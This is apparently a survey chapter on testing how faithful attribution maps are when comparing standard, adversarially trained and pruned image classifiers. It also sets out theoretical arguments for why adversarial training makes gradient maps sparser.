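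Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining creates a different problem, since the maps come from the original network but the accuracy is measured on the retrained one. They argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that the pixels were uninformative. Suppose two features each reveal the class perfectly and a network uses only the first. A correct map ranks that feature highest, but when it is removed, the retrained network uses the second feature and loses no accuracy, so the map appears to be wrong. Hooker and colleagues address this by testing many removal levels and looking for the sudden drop in accuracy that comes once all the redundant features are gone.

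*GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as indicating the dataset's key features more than a particular model's. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove a version of this using two coin tosses, where the label is the result of the first. A map that always ranks the first toss higher, whichever toss the model used, carries no information about the model. It still gets the best possible ROAR score, because removing that toss leaves nothing to predict the label from.

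ROAR's reliance on retraining is a serious weakness when the question is how training changes a network. If adversarial training or pruning makes a network ignore some useful pixels, a retrained network may start using them again. For models that explicitly select features, Hooker and colleagues advise masking the ignored inputs before retraining. This is feasible for a pruned network in which some inputs are no longer connected to the output, but an adversarially trained network has no explicit list of ignored pixels to mask. ROAR also takes a lot of compute, since comparing three training procedures with one attribution method, five removal levels and five runs requires 75 trainings from scratch. Researchers have still used a variant of ROAR, called DiffROAR, to study adversarial training.

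The shape of the removed region also matters, since a retrained network can learn to infer the class from its outline. Song and colleagues found a related bias towards smooth maps. On photographs of birds, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71.0% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%. Neither method used information about the model to choose which pixels to remove.

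Blurring an attribution map with a Gaussian filter cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. So a training procedure that makes maps smoother may improve their ROAD score without making them more faithful.

### EvalAttAI: adding the map to the image

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, avoid both removal and retraining. They add a scaled-down copy of the attribution map $a$ to the image, repeatedly, and record how the network's accuracy changes:

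$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a scaling factor, unrelated to the budget in adversarial training. The pixels with the largest attributions change most, so a steeper fall in accuracy counts as greater faithfulness. To make networks comparable, Nielsen and colleagues divide each accuracy curve by the curve obtained by adding a random noise map to the same network's images. They also run Deletion and Insertion, using random pixel removal or insertion as the baseline.

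One study compared three image classifiers: a standard ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on images with Gaussian noise, and a Bayesian network that carries a mean and a covariance through each layer. The study calls the second network robust, but none of the three was adversarially trained. Their validation accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were 84%, 70% and 68%, respectively. The table shows which of six attribution methods ranked first and last for each network. Guided Backprop is a variant of Vanilla Gradient that blocks negative signals at each ReLU.

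| Test | Standard: first / last | Noise-trained: first / last | Bayesian: first / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Integrated Gradients / Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop / Vanilla Gradient | Integrated Gradients / Grad-CAM |
| Insertion | Grad-CAM / Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM / Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM / Guided Backprop |
| EvalAttAI | SmoothGrad / Grad-CAM | Vanilla Gradient / Grad-CAM | Vanilla Gradient / Grad-CAM |

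Deletion and Insertion rank the attribution methods in nearly opposite orders, even after normalisation. EvalAttAI is more consistent, with Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad in the top two places for every network. Grad-CAM ranks last, but this is little evidence about its usual form, because Nielsen and colleagues applied it to the first convolutional layer instead of the last. Across CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets, they found no network that was more explainable under all six methods. The Bayesian network did best when they used Vanilla Gradient.

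EvalAttAI can be consistent and still be an unfair test of robust networks. When the map is a gradient of the loss, adding it to the image is close to a step of an adversarial attack. Adversarial training makes a network resist such steps, so its accuracy would fall less than a standard network's, and its map would look less faithful.

Normalising by the noise baseline can have the opposite effect. Suppose that adding the map lowers two networks' accuracy from 80% to 40%, while random noise lowers the standard network's accuracy to 50% and leaves the noise-trained network's at 80%. Dividing the accuracy with the map by the accuracy with noise gives 0.8 for the standard network and 0.5 for the noise-trained one, which favours the noise-trained network although both maps had the same effect. Both problems arise because the measure used to judge the maps depends on robustness, which differs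 between the networks.

### FunnyBirds: images with removable parts

A synthetic dataset lets researchers remove part of an object without leaving an unnatural hole in the image. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides 50,000 training and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the software can render any bird with one of these parts missing. The training set also includes incomplete birds, so such images are not out of distribution at test time. During training, every species that fits an incomplete bird's remaining parts counts as a correct answer.

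To test faithfulness, the tester removes each part of the bird in turn and records how far the logit of the correct species drops. They then add up the attributions inside each part and compare the ranking of parts by attribution with the ranking by logit drop. The ranking by logit drop is only an approximate ground truth because it treats each part as acting alone, while a network may respond to combinations, such as a particular beak with particular wings.

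To guard against trivially explainable models, the protocol reports accuracy and the share of background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%. Without these checks, a network that responded to everything in the image could score well with a map that highlighted everything.

General-purpose attribution methods had higher overall scores on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and their ranking changed between networks. The best method for a standard network may therefore not be the best for a robust or pruned one.

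FunnyBirds would suit a comparison of training procedures because each network could learn from images with missing parts during its own training, including adversarial training. But the results would apply only to networks trained on cartoon birds, and couldn't show whether an existing medical or traffic-sign classifier has better attribution maps. A procedure that changes how networks use texture or cluttered backgrounds might also have little effect on such simple images.

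### The in-domain single-deletion score

For natural photographs, Hesse and colleagues later developed the in-domain single-deletion score. "In-domain" means that the network has seen images with the same kind of deletion during training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide each image into a grid of patches, 16 in the main experiments.
2. Fine-tune the network for 30 epochs, or passes through the training set, with one random patch blanked out in half of the images.
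3. For each test image, delete one patch at a time and record how far the correct class's logit drops.
4. Sum the attributions within each patch and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the logit drops.

The equal mix of intact and incomplete images in step 2 matches the test, which gives both kinds equal weight by comparing the intact image with each of its 16 incomplete versions. The deleted patch is chosen at random, so its position gives no clue to the class. One fine-tuned network can also be used for every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

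If $F(x_n)$ is the correct class's logit for image $n$, $x_n^{(m)}$ is the image without patch $m$, and $A_m(x_n)$ is the sum of the attributions in that patch, the score is

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big( \big(A_1(x_n), \dots, A_P(x_n)\big), \; \big(F(x_n) - F(x_n^{(1)}), \dots, F(x_n) - F(x_n^{(P)})\big) \Big)$$

Here $r$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which falls to −1 when the two rankings are opposite. Suppose an image has four patches and a logit of 10 when intact:

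| Patch | Attribution sum | Logit without the patch | Logit drop | Rank by attribution | Rank by drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |

The rankings differ by one place for A and for B, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times (4^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

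Halving all the logits halves the drops but keeps their order, so the score stays at 0.8. Raising A's attribution from 5 to 50 makes the map much sparser but doesn't change the score either. The score therefore avoids the scale effects that distort Deletion, Insertion and the Gini index.

Correlating attributions with the output drops from deleting single patches treats importance as the effect of deleting one patch. For the linear model $F(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ with the input $(1, 10)$, setting each feature to zero lowers the output by 2 and 10 respectively, so the second feature matters more by this measure. The gradient is $(2, 1)$, so Vanilla Gradient ranks the first feature higher and gets a correlation of −1, even though it gives the model's slope exactly. The drops are also hard to rank when patches are redundant. If any one of several patches is enough for the prediction, deleting a single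 patch changes almost nothing, and tiny fluctuations decide the ranking.

Hesse and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had substantially changed their networks. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images hardly changed, and a version without batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the network's internal signals, lost only 0.67 points. The probability that ResNet-50 assigned to the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Its Grad-CAM maps changed by 0.047, compared with 0.193 between those two architectures. The ranking of attribution methods also stayed largely the same when they changed the number of patches or the value that filled them.

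On the fine-tuned ResNet-50, the best general-purpose method, a version of Integrated Gradients, scored only 0.255, and Vanilla Gradient scored 0.127. The score reached 0.797 for BagNet-33, but that network is built to add up evidence from small patches independently, which matches the test's assumption that patches act alone.

Other design choices had consistent effects on most attribution methods:

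- VGG-16 scored higher than ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 scored lower.
- Deeper and wider networks scored lower.
- Removing batch normalisation raised the scores, and removing the bias terms (constants added within each layer) raised most of them further.
- Attributions for the logits scored higher than attributions for the final probabilities.

More accurate networks also tended to have lower scores. This matters for any comparison involving adversarial training or heavy pruning, since both can reduce accuracy.

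### Fine-tuning a robust or pruned network

Hesse and colleagues compared architectures and layers, and their accuracy table contains no adversarially trained or pruned networks. Lei You (2026) later used the score in *DECAF*, but to rank attribution methods. If the score is used to compare training procedures, the fine-tuning in step 2 could undo the property being compared, and the published checks don't rule this out.

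Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, including those that pruning set to zero, so a pruned network could become dense again. Holding the pruning mask fixed prevents this, and counting the zeros afterwards checks that the mask held. But the surviving weights still change, so even with a fixed mask, comparing attribution maps after fine-tuning can't isolate the effect of removing weights.

An adversarially trained network has no equivalent of the pruning mask, which can be held fixed during fine-tuning. Its robustness comes from the maximisation inside the training objective, and nothing in 30 epochs of fine-tuning with the ordinary loss would preserve it. Accuracy on intact images wouldn't reveal a drop in robustness and might even rise. Similar Grad-CAM maps wouldn't show that the network was still robust either, because Nourelahi and colleagues found nearly identical Grad-CAM localisation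 scores for standard and robust ResNet-50 networks. A better check is to run the same attack with the same perturbation budget before and after fine-tuning, and to compare the Vanilla Gradient maps, where adversarial training has a visible effect.

The obvious remedy is to keep the original objective during fine-tuning. For a robust network, each image with a deleted patch would also receive the worst-case perturbation $\delta$:

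$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y), m} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(\theta, x^{(m)} + \delta, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $m$ is a random patch half the time and no patch otherwise. The standard network would get the same images without $\delta$, and the pruned network would keep its mask. A cleaner design, which needs more compute, includes deleted patches in every training procedure from the first epoch, as FunnyBirds does with missing parts. Both designs compare patch-tolerant versions of the three procedures, so their conclusions apply to the original networks only to the extent that the original networks' attribution maps resemble those of the new networks.

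Skipping the fine-tuning is another option. On the standard ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found that single-deletion scores with and without it ranked attribution methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Fine-tuning did change the scores themselves, lowering Grad-CAM's from 0.342 to 0.236. Because this comparison covers methods on one standard network, the ranking of different networks could still depend on fine-tuning. Reporting scores with and without it would show whether the conclusion does.

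*DECAF* handles unfamiliar images differently. Starting from a blank image, it gradually reveals an image and an altered copy, such as one with a patch missing, and tracks the difference between the model's outputs for the two. If the outputs for the complete images clearly differ, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If the final outputs are almost the same, all earlier differences count as fragility.

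In tests on ImageNet photographs with swapped backgrounds, changing only how the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. The evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. Measuring the two separately could help distinguish what a robust or pruned network relies on from how it reacts to half-hidden images, without any fine-tuning. However, a fixed threshold determines which outputs count as "almost the same". Halving a network's logits would make more pairs of outputs meet that criterion, so a comparison would need a threshold adjusted to each network's output scale.

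### How much maps differ between retrained copies

Training involves chance, through the initial weights and the order of the data, and the random seed controls both. Two networks from the same procedure can therefore have similar accuracy and different maps. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured this by training a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a given map. If the classifier's accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the two networks is

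$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

Consistency is 100% when the classifier can only guess and 0% when it is always right. For four copies of a small handwritten-digit network, the classifier told any two apart with 97 to 98% accuracy, which is a consistency of about 5%. Consistency averaged about 33% for chest X-ray networks trained with different seeds or data order.

These figures show that the differences are detectable, but they could still be small. If one network always gave a single corner pixel a slightly higher value, a classifier could identify its maps perfectly. Watson and colleagues also use the classifier's accuracy on its own training data, which can overstate the difference when maps have many pixels.

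Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared the maps directly and found more agreement. They trained ten versions each of several networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. Grad-CAM and LIME maps were mostly similar within an architecture, though less so for some architectures. Agreement between architectures was generally weak, even at similar accuracy. But they retrained only the last few layers and froze the rest, so the ten versions of each network were mostly identical. Full retraining would probably produce more variation.

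Summaries of attributions can vary less between training runs than single maps do. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that maps can vary between seeds, but finds that its correlations between the attributions of whole image regions are stable. Hesse and colleagues report rank correlations of at least 0.996 between the results of five fine-tuning runs. All five runs used the same pretrained ResNet-50, so this figure reflects only the randomness of fine-tuning.

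The number of networks therefore matters more than the number of images when comparing training procedures. Scoring one standard and one robust network on thousands of photographs measures the difference between those two networks precisely, but it can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the seed. Separating them requires training several networks with each procedure and comparing the difference between procedures with the variation among networks trained the same way.

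### Matching images, accuracy and settings

Many comparisons use only images that all the networks classify correctly, so that the maps for each image all concern the same, correct class. Which images remain depends largely on the least accurate network. If a standard network is right on 90% of the images and a robust one on 60%, the shared set can contain at most two-thirds of the standard network's correct cases, probably the easier ones. A stricter filter, which Hesse and colleagues criticise in earlier work, keeps only the 250 images that a network classifies correctly with the most confidence, and these may not represent the rest. Reporting the size of the shared set and the scores on all images shows how much the filter affects the results.

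Filtering images doesn't make the networks equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, Nielsen and colleagues compared networks whose accuracies differed by up to 16 percentage points. To narrow the gap, researchers can stop the standard network's training early or choose a pruning level that barely reduces accuracy. But a partly trained network may have unusual attribution maps. Plotting each procedure's attribution scores against accuracy at several accuracy levels avoids relying on one artificial match.

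Attribution settings need similar care. In Nourelahi and colleagues' study, Meaningful Perturbation needed far fewer optimisation steps on robust networks than on standard ones. Even on a single network, changing the baseline moved Integrated Gradients' in-domain single-deletion score from 0.196 to 0.255. A difference of that size between two networks could come from a setting that suits one of them better. Each network should get the same amount of tuning, on images not used for the final score.

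A random map shows what each network would score without any real attribution. Subtracting this score is especially useful for the redundancy problem. In the earlier example of two models with four equally important features, all maps get the same Deletion score on a given model, so the subtraction leaves zero for both models and removes the false difference between them. It doesn't equalise the best score that each model allows, so the remaining gaps are still not on a common scale. The random map should be as smooth as the real one, because ROAR and ROAD give smooth maps better scores, which makes scattered random pixels too easy to beat.

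### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Train several networks per procedure, for instance five, with the same architecture and data, and compare the difference between procedures with the spread among seeds.
- Report each network's accuracy, average confidence, accuracy under a stated attack and weight sparsity, and repeat these measurements after any fine-tuning.
- During fine-tuning, keep the adversarial objective for robust networks and the mask for pruned ones.
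- Use a faithfulness score that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs, and check the result with a second kind of test.
- Give scores for all images as well as for those that every network classifies correctly.
- Compare the procedures at similar accuracy as well as at their best accuracy.
- Tune the attribution method equally for each network, on separate images.
- Score a random map of matching smoothness on every network.

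## Why adversarial training makes gradient maps sparser

Part of the difference between the gradient maps of standard and adversarially trained models comes from the training objective. When an attacker may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, adversarial training penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and this penalty removes features that predict the label only weakly. For a linear model, the argument takes a few lines of algebra. Researchers have extended parts of it to neural networks, but only with stronger assumptions or weaker conclusions.

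### A linear classifier under attack

Take a classifier for two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, that computes $F(x) = w \cdot x$ and predicts its sign. The margin $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and the usual losses fall as the margin grows. As in the earlier linear examples, the gradient is $w$ at every input.

Because an $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each feature separately, the attacker can pick the most damaging change for every feature at once, $\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Each feature then costs the classifier $\varepsilon |w_i|$ of margin:

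$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; y\, w \cdot (x + \delta) \;=\; y\, w \cdot x \;-\; \varepsilon \|w\|_1, \qquad \|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i|$$

Adversarial training minimises the loss at this reduced margin, so it penalises the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient even though the objective contains no explicit gradient penalty.

Suppose there are two features, a strong one equal to $y$ and a weak one equal to $0.05y$, and the budget is $0.1$. On unmodified data the margin is $w_1 + 0.05 w_2$, so a positive weight on either feature helps. Under attack, for non-negative weights, it becomes

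$$w_1 + 0.05 w_2 - 0.1\,(w_1 + w_2) = 0.9 w_1 - 0.05 w_2$$

Any weight on the weak second feature now does harm, because the attacker can move that feature by twice its size and reverse its sign. A negative weight would do more harm than a positive one, so the best $w_2$ is zero. The feature's attribution is then zero under both Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients.

Standard training would have kept the weak feature. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, every step moves them in the direction $(1, 0.05)$, so they stay in that ratio. With a single weak feature, the standard and adversarially trained models have nearly the same map. With 400 weak features, each equal to $0.05y$, the strong feature accounts for only $1/21$, or about 5%, of the standard model's Vanilla Gradient total. That model has weights $(1, 0.05, \dots, 0.05)$ and a margin of 2 on unmodified data, but its $\ell_1$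 norm is 21, so the attack lowers the margin by 2.1 and flips every prediction. Adversarial training sets all 400 small weights to zero, so the strong feature accounts for the entire map.

As with the earlier pair of linear models, the sparser map is no more faithful than the denser one. Dropping weak features can also reduce accuracy on real data, where many noisy features may together contain information that the strong ones lack.

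The budget acts as a threshold. At $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the weak feature in the two-feature example would survive because it still adds $0.01 w_2$ to the worst-case margin, but its value relative to the strong feature's would drop from 1/20 to 1/96.

### Why an ℓ2 attack has no such preference

For any norm that limits the attack, the loss of margin is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights:

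$$\|w\|_\star = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w \cdot \delta$$

The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, because an attacker who can change the input $x$ by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$ does best by moving it directly against $w$, which lowers $w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon \|w\|_2 = \varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$.

The two penalties affect small weights very differently. Start from $w = (1, 0)$ in the two-feature example and raise $w_2$ to $0.05$. The margin on unmodified data increases by $0.0025$. The new weight also lets the $\ell_\infty$ attack reduce the margin by a further $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$, twice the gain. An $\ell_2$ attack of size $0.1$ reduces it by only a further $0.1 \times (\sqrt{1.0025} - 1)$, or about $0.0001$, so keeping the weak feature increases the margin under that attack. Among all weight vectors of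 the same Euclidean length, the one with the largest margin under the $\ell_2$ attack is proportional to $(1, 0.05)$, the same ratio as after standard training.

When several features are equally strong, adversarial training with $\ell_2$-bounded perturbations favors spreading the weight across them, because this lowers the $\ell_2$ norm. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ both have an $\ell_1$ norm of 1, but their $\ell_2$ norms are 1 and 0.71. A claim that adversarial training makes gradient maps sparser is therefore incomplete without the norm used to bound the perturbations.

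### Weak features in one-layer networks

The features in the example above have no noise. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyzes random features in one-layer networks, including logistic regression, with any convex loss that falls as the margin grows. They first shift each feature so that its averages in the two classes are equally far from zero, on opposite sides. The strength of feature $i$ is then $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y x_i]$, which in the example is 1 for the strong feature and 0.05 for the weak one.

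Their main theorem describes how the weights change, on average, in one step of stochastic gradient descent on adversarial examples. It applies to any group $S$ of features that are independent of the remaining features once the label is known. If all the group's weights are zero, each starts to grow in the direction of its feature's strength. Otherwise the average growth of the group's weights satisfies

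$$\overline{\Delta}_S \;\le\; \overline{g'}\,(a_S - \varepsilon)$$

Here $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of the loss, which is never negative. The group's average strength, $a_S$, is weighted by the size of the weights, and strength counts as negative where a weight has the wrong sign. If the budget exceeds the strength, the right-hand side is negative and the weights shrink, and they shrink faster when the gap is wider. The slope $\overline{g'}$ tends to be large while the model still makes many errors, so most of this selection should happen early in training.

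The theorem covers an average training step rather than the final weights, which Chalasani and colleagues considered too difficult to analyse directly. Its independence condition is also hard to meet in photographs, because neighbouring pixels vary together. Allowing groups of features helps only if some group is independent of everything else in the picture.

To get from weights to attributions, they show that for a one-layer network Integrated Gradients has a simple closed form:

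$$\phi^{\mathrm{IG}}(x) = \big[F(x) - F(x')\big]\, \frac{(x - x') \odot w}{(x - x') \cdot w}$$

Each feature receives a share of the output change proportional to its contribution to $w \cdot x$, so a zero weight means a zero attribution. For the same networks, adversarial training is provably equivalent to standard training with a penalty on unstable attributions. The penalty is the largest sum of absolute attributions that Integrated Gradients assigns to the change in loss between $x$ and any input within the budget.

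They then trained convolutional networks on three image datasets and logistic regressions on two tabular datasets, and measured map sparsity with the Gini index. For comparison, they trained models on unmodified data with an explicit $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights. The table gives the change in the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps relative to standard training, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

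| Dataset | Budget | Adversarial training | ℓ1 penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | +0.06 (0.8) | +0.004 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | +0.06 (4.7) | +0.008 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1/255 | +0.081 (0.57) | +0.022 (1.51) |
| Mushroom (table) | 0.1 | +0.06 (2.5) | +0.06 (2.6) |
| Spambase (table) | 0.1 | +0.17 (0.9) | +0.15 (0.1) |

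For logistic regression, adversarial training and penalising the weights make gradient maps sparser by similar amounts, as the linear theory predicts, because the gradient is proportional to the weights. For the convolutional networks, penalising the weights has a much smaller effect than adversarial training. A deep network's gradient combines weights from many layers, so the output can be very sensitive to a pixel even when the individual weights are small. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity directly.

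The gains on images look modest partly because even a standard network's maps are fairly sparse, since most of an MNIST picture is black. Chalasani and colleagues found gains of 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for deep networks, so the effect isn't limited to Integrated Gradients. However, no theorem supports these measurements for deep networks.

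### Distance to the boundary and resemblance to the image

People who look at gradient maps from robust networks often remark that the maps resemble the image, which is a different property from sparsity. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer an explanation based on geometry. They define a classifier's robustness at $x$ as the Euclidean distance $\rho(x)$ from $x$ to the nearest input with a different prediction. For the linear classifier this is

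$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\, |\cos \angle(x, w)|$$

With the gradient in place of $w$, the same quantity is called the alignment between the image and its gradient map. In the linear case, the alignment equals the distance to the boundary. For a given image, that distance can grow only if the gradient points more closely in the direction of the image, so the map looks more like the image.

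Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks can make a model's gradient map sparser but less aligned with the input. In the example with 400 weak features, the standard model's weights are proportional to the input, so its alignment is as high as possible, at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. After $\ell_\infty$ training, only the strong feature remains and the alignment falls to 1. The decision boundary is then closer to the input in Euclidean distance, although the smallest $\ell_\infty$ attack that flips the prediction has grown from about 0.095 to 1.

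For deep networks the identity becomes an inequality. Etmann and colleagues replace the true distance with an estimate $\tilde\rho(x)$ that treats the network as linear around $x$. They also replace the gradient of one class with $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the gap between the predicted class's logit and that of its nearest competitor. For networks with ReLU activations they obtain

$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|_2}$$

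where $\alpha^\dagger$ is the alignment of $g^\dagger$ with the image and $\beta^\dagger$ is the part of the logit gap that comes from the network's bias terms. When the last term is small, a distant boundary forces a high alignment. When it is large, the network can be robust while its gradient looks nothing like the image.

They tested this on 16 MNIST networks and a series of ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet. They made the networks robust by penalising the gradient of the loss instead of using adversarial training. This let them vary robustness smoothly, but it leaves open whether adversarial training behaves the same way. Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

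Across individual images, Etmann and colleagues found that robustness and alignment were closely correlated on MNIST but not on ImageNet. Although a ResNet-50 with higher median robustness tends to have more image-like maps, within one such network a prediction far from the decision boundary is no more likely to have an image-like map than one close to it. The researchers attribute the weak relationship to non-linearity and conjecture that their penalty makes ImageNet networks more nearly linear. In support of this, the alignment term's share of the right-hand side of the inequality grew from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the networks became more robust.

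Alignment is also a fragile measure because it depends on how the pixel values are shifted and scaled. In a black region of an image, the gradient contributes nothing to the numerator, even if the network relies on that region being black.

### Robustness off the data manifold

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel patterns. Researchers model this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A small step along the surface leads to another plausible photograph, while a step off it adds something like static. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that robust networks have recognisable gradients because steps off the manifold barely affect their output.

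The first part of the argument is a short proof. For small noise $u$, the output changes by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot u$. If $u$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel, the expected squared change is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. If only the off-manifold part of the noise remains, it is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla^{\mathrm{off}} f(x)\|^2$, where $\nabla^{\mathrm{off}} f$ is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface. As the noise shrinks,

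$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\mathrm{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \;\to\; \frac{\|\nabla^{\mathrm{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

A network that hardly reacts to off-manifold noise, relative to noise in general, is therefore a network whose gradient lies almost along the manifold.

The Bayes-optimal classifier gives the true probability of each class for every image. Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, which contains all the information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They prove that the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient is confined to the signal. If cats and dogs appear against the same variety of backgrounds, its gradient is zero on the background.

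It is less clear why ordinary robust training should produce such a network, since the attacker's budget applies equally to directions on and off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the ordinary loss, which is the other half of the objective. Reducing the network's response along the manifold raises this loss because it makes the training images harder to tell apart, while reducing the response off the manifold does not, because no training images lie there. They acknowledge that this explanation is not rigorous, and their support for it is mainly experimental.

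The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, including adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, provided an estimate of the manifold. With little or no robust training, the networks reacted more strongly to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Moderate robust training reversed this and barely affected accuracy. When robust training exceeded a certain strength, the networks also stopped reacting to changes along the manifold, and accuracy fell steeply.

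One measure of how natural the gradients looked was their similarity to the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that can estimate which direction makes an image more probable. The similarity peaked at the intermediate strength of adversarial training and then declined, so more robustness does not always improve the maps, even when they are judged by visual appeal.

This theory explains why gradients look like parts of the image, but it predicts sparse maps only where the signal covers few pixels. Srinivas and colleagues note that with many diverse classes, the background may also help identify the class. The whole image is then signal, and even a perfect classifier's gradient would spread over all of it. In the example with 400 weak features, every feature is informative and the data lie along a single line. The standard model's gradient follows that line exactly, but half the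 squared length of the $\ell_\infty$-trained model's gradient is off it, so sparsity from an $\ell_\infty$ attack needs a separate explanation.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the dual-norm argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their training objective has three parts:

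$$\text{average loss} \;+\; \varepsilon\, \mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f) \;+\; \lambda\, R(\theta)$$

The second part, a form of total variation, measures how far an attacker within the budget can push the output towards the wrong class, divided by $\varepsilon$ and averaged over the training examples. For a linear model under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, it is exactly $\|w\|_1$. The third part is weight decay, half the sum of the squared weights. This objective matches Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training only for particular losses, which don't include cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

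The theorem describes the network $f$ that minimises this objective as the training set and the hidden layer grow without limit and $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero. Some sequence of these networks, it states, converges to a Bayes classifier, meaning one with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all such classifiers, the limit is one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x \|\nabla f(x)\|_\star + \alpha\, [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

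Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack the first term is the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. The second, the Barron norm, is the smallest amount of weight decay with which a network of this kind, however wide, can represent $f$. Adversarial training thus acts as a tie-breaker between equally good classifiers, in favour of small gradients and simple functions. The theorem assumes that:

- there are two classes, whose data have continuous densities that together are positive throughout a bounded region;
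- the loss changes at a limited rate with the output, and constant classifiers are strictly worse than the best one;
- some function with a finite Barron norm achieves the lowest expected loss;
- $\varepsilon$ shrinks slowly enough compared with the growth of the data and the network, and $\lambda / \varepsilon$ approaches a positive constant $\alpha$.

A two-dimensional artificial dataset illustrates the tie-break. In a central square both labels are equally likely, so no decision boundary there is better than another. Standard training produced a boundary that wound around individual training points. Adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks produced one that ran largely parallel to the axes, so the gradient mostly involved one coordinate at a time. With $\ell_2$ attacks, the boundary was short and roughly diagonal.

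The theorem assumes a positive density throughout a region, which is incompatible with the off-manifold explanation's assumption that images lie on a thin manifold. Cross-entropy satisfies the theorem's conditions, but with a positive density it has only one optimal function, so there are no tied optima to choose between. For the $\ell_1$ loss, ties occur only where both classes are equally likely. These two points follow from the definitions, and they suggest that the sparsity of networks trained with cross-entropy depends on the budget being larger than zero, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

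Ordinary training sets are also far from the theorem's limit. Lunk and colleagues give $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$ as a permissible schedule for $n$ training examples. One quantity that must then approach zero is $(\log n)^{3/2} / (\varepsilon \sqrt{n})$. It is still about 5.9 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and would be about 1.5 for a trillion images. The theorem doesn't provide the constants needed to convert these numbers into an error estimate, but they give little reason to expect its conclusion to hold at ordinary dataset sizes and perturbation budgets.

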